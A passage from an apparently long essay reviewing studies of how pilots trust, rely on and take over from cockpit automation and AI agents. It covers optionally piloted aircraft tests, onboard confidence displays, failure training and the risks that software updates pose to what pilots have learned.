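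Aviators who reported more trust in the automation did not use it more. Their use depended much more on the task. They chose to hand over fuel management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25 and warning lights in 24. They were also more likely to accept the software's suggestion when their workload was high. Using the automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept checking it.

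The aviators used the automation about as much at 70 per cent reliability as at 90. They may not have noticed the difference, which would be understandable after five minutes. But they may also have behaved sensibly, because a busy person can gain from handing over a job even if the automation does it imperfectly. With 17 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The experiment is a good reason not to use a questionnaire to predict reliance, but weak evidence that pilots can't judge reliability.

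### Hands near the switch

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined trust over a much longer period. The study drew on about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023 and on the judgement of two test pilots and three test engineers. The aircraft was a light two-seater that could fly with or without a pilot aboard. It could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, and the pilot could disengage the autonomy and fly manually.

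In the researchers' model, a person takes over when his trust in the software is below the threshold he needs to let it continue. Danger can raise that threshold, so a pilot can take over even if he trusts the software as much as he did a minute ago.

During take-off, the level of trust the pilot needed to leave the software in control rose with the aircraft's speed, and he kept a hand over the disengage switch. This threshold fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure, and was highest during landing. In cruise, the software always held its course more precisely than the pilot and gave a smoother ride, and his trust in it grew slowly. On the ground, he sometimes took over only because he found the software's taxiing too gentle, though the engineers thought it was working correctly.

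Some tests involved shaking the aircraft on purpose to measure its response. In these tests, the pilots accepted larger and faster motions when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew the software had finer control.

These observations are plausible, but the trust curves are weak evidence. The pilots and engineers drew them long after the flights, while reviewing cockpit videos and flight data. They inferred trust partly from when the pilot disengaged the software, so the curves can't show that low trust caused him to disengage it. Most of the paper's authors also work for Ribbit, the company that makes the software.

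The finding about the position of the pilots' hands is more useful because a camera can record it during any flight. It also shows that the test pilots protected themselves by preparing to take over in the phases they considered risky. A fighter pilot whose hands and eyes are busy with the radar can't do this.

### Reading about an agent or practising with it

Pilots will need some introduction to an agent before they fly with it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of introducing people to an agent. The 60 participants were students and staff at a university who played video games, and were not recruited as pilots. Each participant flew one aircraft in a simple computer game while a rule-based agent flew another, and together they searched a map for targets and identified weapons. The agent could choose its own priorities, follow the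 participant's priorities or fly to a point the participant selected.

Twenty people read a six-page description of how the agent worked and what it was good at. Another 20 practised with it for one round, and the rest did neither. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

The agent's aircraft was tougher than the participant's, so it made sense to give the agent the dangerous job of identifying weapons. The two groups that received an introduction discovered this sooner than the third. Those who had read their introduction adopted the strategy fastest, but many stuck to it so cautiously that they missed the highest scores, and eight said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. The group that had practised was more willing to let the agent make its own decisions. By the last two rounds, all three groups played in similar ways, and they averaged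 almost the same scores over the four rounds: 1,287 for those who had read, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the third group.

The participants still found the agent hard to predict. After the last round, the researchers asked whether it would fly to a single nearby target or a more distant cluster. Of the readers, 60 per cent answered correctly, compared with 47 per cent of those who had practised and 45 per cent of the rest. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Participants were much better at predicting whether the agent would turn aside for targets on its way somewhere else, which they could see on the screen. People seem to have learned the agent's visible habits more easily than the rule behind its choices.

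Seven participants gave the agent so many detailed orders that they neglected their own aircraft, and some were overwhelmed or lost the round. A fighter pilot who did the same with a drone could be killed. The researchers sensibly recommend combining a written description, structured practice and time to experiment, but they did not test the combination. The agent was also far simpler than a neural network.

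### Shifting control in a simulated Rafale

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* reports the STAR-SKY pilot study, which used a more realistic mission. Participants played a Rafale pilot who had to attack three ground targets, refuel in the air, avoid missile sites and stay out of forbidden airspace. They flew without help, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that offered to take over height and heading and fly to the next goal. They could accept or reject the offer.

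| Mode | Mission performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) | Alertness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64% | 33% | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Autopilot | 81% | 13% | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| AI offers to take over | 89% | 8% | 12.6 | 4.4 |

Every measure improved with more automation, including workload, which did not change in the Army experiment. But the paper doesn't say how many people took part or whether they were trained pilots. The averages are consistent with eight flights in each mode, perhaps by four people who flew each mode twice. With so few flights, one bad mission could change the results a lot.

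Some of the improvement may also be due to practice. The paper lists the flights as no help, autopilot and AI, followed by the same three again. If everyone flew them in that order, participants had the most practice on the mission when they used the AI in each round.

The paper also describes an automatic mode, in which the AI takes control by itself under preset conditions. The results don't include this mode, or an AI that made a bad offer or failed after taking over. The study therefore suggests that this kind of help is useful when it works, but it doesn't show whether participants would have noticed a failure.

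### The cost of handing over

Older research gives good reason to test what happens when automation fails. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system. When the system failed, those who had relied on it took longer to decide, and they had understood the situation less well. Their understanding suffered less when the system left them part of the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought this happened mainly because people had become passive. People who watch a machine choose a route can see the facts without working out what they mean, which they would have to do to choose the route themselves.

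In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked each form of automation by how much of the work it did, using the four stages of Parasuraman's model. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. But it tended to reduce people's awareness of the situation and worsen their performance after the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action.

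The F-35's identification software is on the analysis side of that boundary, while Centaur and the X-62A's agents choose manoeuvres. Based on this evidence, a pilot should expect Centaur to help more than the F-35's software when it works normally and to cause more trouble when it fails.

Researchers disagree about whether the finding applies to experts doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the pattern among nuclear plant operators in a control-room simulator. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex work settings. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the study had no measure of routine performance, used an unsuitable form of automation and may have had too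 few participants. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off.

A trained crew with good displays and procedures might well avoid the loss seen in laboratory experiments. But a nuclear operator usually has colleagues to help and several minutes to respond, and a fighter pilot may have neither. Until somebody tests this in a fighter cockpit, it is safer to assume that the loss occurs there too.

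Handing a fight over to an agent can be the right choice even if the pilot often loses when the agent fails, because failures may be rare. In an invented example, a pilot loses 10 per cent of fights when he flies them himself. With an agent flying, he loses 6 per cent when it works and 50 per cent when it fails, so he is better off with the agent as long as it fails in fewer than about 9 per cent of fights. If practice at taking over cuts the losses after a failure to 30 per cent, the limit rises to about 17 per cent. Takeover training can therefore improve a pilot's chances as much as a more reliable agent can.

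The pilot also has to keep the skills he would need to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A fighter pilot who lets an agent manage his long-range fights might likewise still fly well but judge distances and timing badly. He would need regular practice fights without the agent, which use up flying hours.

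### Who starts the handover?

How control passes between the pilot and the automation also affects how well the pilot copes. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 rated Army aviators on the same kind of desktop task that Ranes and colleagues used. The software calculated workload from the combination of jobs under way and chose which job to automate. In some trials the aviator decided whether to accept the suggested change, and in others the software took over the job without the aviator's approval. The researchers also varied whether a display explained the automation's state and reasons.

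Aviators understood the situation better when they handed tasks to the automation themselves. They also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking the tasks they had handed over. This supports adaptable automation, at least for a pilot who is awake and able to respond.

The fuller display increased workload, which surprised the researchers, who had predicted that explanations would reduce it. Aviators also understood the situation better with the simpler display. Reading the explanations added a fifth task to the four they already had, which is also a reason to keep a firing cue short. Results were worst when the full display was combined with a forced handover. Vogl and colleagues recommend a simple display by default, with explanations on demand or in quieter phases.

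### Trust that follows the conditions

A pilot's trust in an AI agent can match its average reliability but still be wrong in critical conditions. Suppose an agent succeeds in 98 per cent of fights with clean sensor data but only 80 per cent under jamming, and the enemy jams in one fight out of 20. Its overall success rate is about 97 per cent, so a pilot who always expects it to succeed 97 per cent of the time seems well calibrated. But he should trust it slightly more when the sensor data is clean and much less under jamming. Lee and See call the ability to tell such differences the resolution of trust.

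The pilot would learn how reliable the AI is on average long before he learned how reliable it is under jamming. In 100 fights, he would encounter jamming about five times, and there is about a one in three chance that he would see no failures in those five.

There is some evidence that experienced pilots can judge each machine separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulator experiment in which fighter pilots watched four uncrewed wingmen for errors and chose one of them to strike a ground target. Each pilot made 24 observations of reliable and unreliable drones. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others, although earlier research had suggested that it would.

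This is a useful skill for a pilot who leads several drones, but it is easier than the one Roper had in mind. The pilot could compare four aircraft side by side and see which one misbehaved. With an AI copilot, he has to recognise when the same program that worked five minutes ago is in conditions it can't handle. The test pilots that Koltai and colleagues studied had an easier task with Auto GCAS, which has one job and follows fixed rules.

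The evidence so far supports a limited version of Roper's instinct. Pilots can probably learn to recognise failures that are fairly common, immediately visible and linked to something they can perceive, such as cloud in front of an infrared sensor. They are unlikely to learn about rare or hidden failures from experience alone.

### Confidence displays and practice with failures

Software can help pilots judge when to rely on it by showing how confident it is. As part of ACE, the company SoarTech tested a display that showed pilots how trustworthy the AI was, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). The best evidence for the idea comes from an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, in which 30 instructor pilots flew approaches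 in a simulator with a neural network that gave advice on icing. All of them knew how reliable the aid was overall, but only half also saw its current confidence.

The pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. These findings are much stronger evidence than a rise in reported trust, because the display changed what pilots did and the results improved.

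Such a display helps the pilot only if its confidence figures are accurate. A neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a kind of input was absent from its training data, such as signals from an enemy radar in its wartime mode. If the display then shows 95 per cent, the pilot will be less likely to check. Developers should test whether the confidence figures match the results. About 90 per cent of the contacts that a program labels hostile with 90 per cent confidence should be hostile, including in trials with jamming and decoys. A plain warning that the situation is unlike the training data may be less misleading than a number.

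Practice with an aid's failures also helps. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some received wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had experienced the failures checked its later advice more thoroughly, but the training did not completely prevent people from following false advice.

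This is a reason to train fighter crews in simulator sessions where the agent fails in several ways and without warning. Instructors would also have to include many flights in which nothing goes wrong. If the agent failed in every session, pilots would learn to expect failure and might take over too early in combat.

Test pilots, whose job is to watch for failures, may not be the right people to test this on. A squadron pilot who has flown 200 uneventful sorties with the same agent is more likely to have stopped watching for them. Except for the tests of the optionally piloted aircraft, the experiments described here lasted minutes to hours for each participant, so they can provide little evidence about trust that builds up over months.

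### After a software update

An update that improves the software can still make what a pilot has learned about it unreliable. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* with online participants who decided when to accept a program's advice. Participants learned which cases the program got wrong. When a more accurate version made mistakes in new cases, the person and the program together could do worse than before.

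Suppose 10 of every 100 fights take place over water, and an agent loses all of those and wins the rest. The pilot has learned this and flies those ten himself, winning nine, so together they win 99. A new version of the agent wins every fight over water but loses five over mountains. Alone, the agent now wins 95 per cent of its fights instead of 90. But the pilot still takes over above water, where he loses one fight that the agent would have won, and he still trusts the agent over mountains, where it loses five, so together they win only 94.

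Once the pilot knows about the mountains, the new version is better, because he can let the agent fight over water and fly the other five himself. The danger is in the period before he learns this. If engineers retrain the agent every week, as Helsing did for the Gripen tests, that period might never end.

Bansal and colleagues suggest training the new version with an extra penalty for errors in cases that the old version got right. The program may be somewhat less accurate as a result, but its users would be better able to anticipate its mistakes. This tradeoff would often be worthwhile in a crewed fighter. Predictability is less useful in an uncrewed aircraft that nobody supervises, so the two aircraft might reasonably carry different versions of the same agent.

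Developers could also run both versions through the same simulated fights and give pilots a short list of the conditions in which the new one does worse. A list alone is probably not enough, since some readers in the experiment by Bowers and colleagues needed a round or two to use what they had read. Pilots should fly the changed cases in a simulator before they rely on the update. If an air force can't spare that time for every update, it should update the agent less often, or let the new version only advise until its pilots have had that practice.
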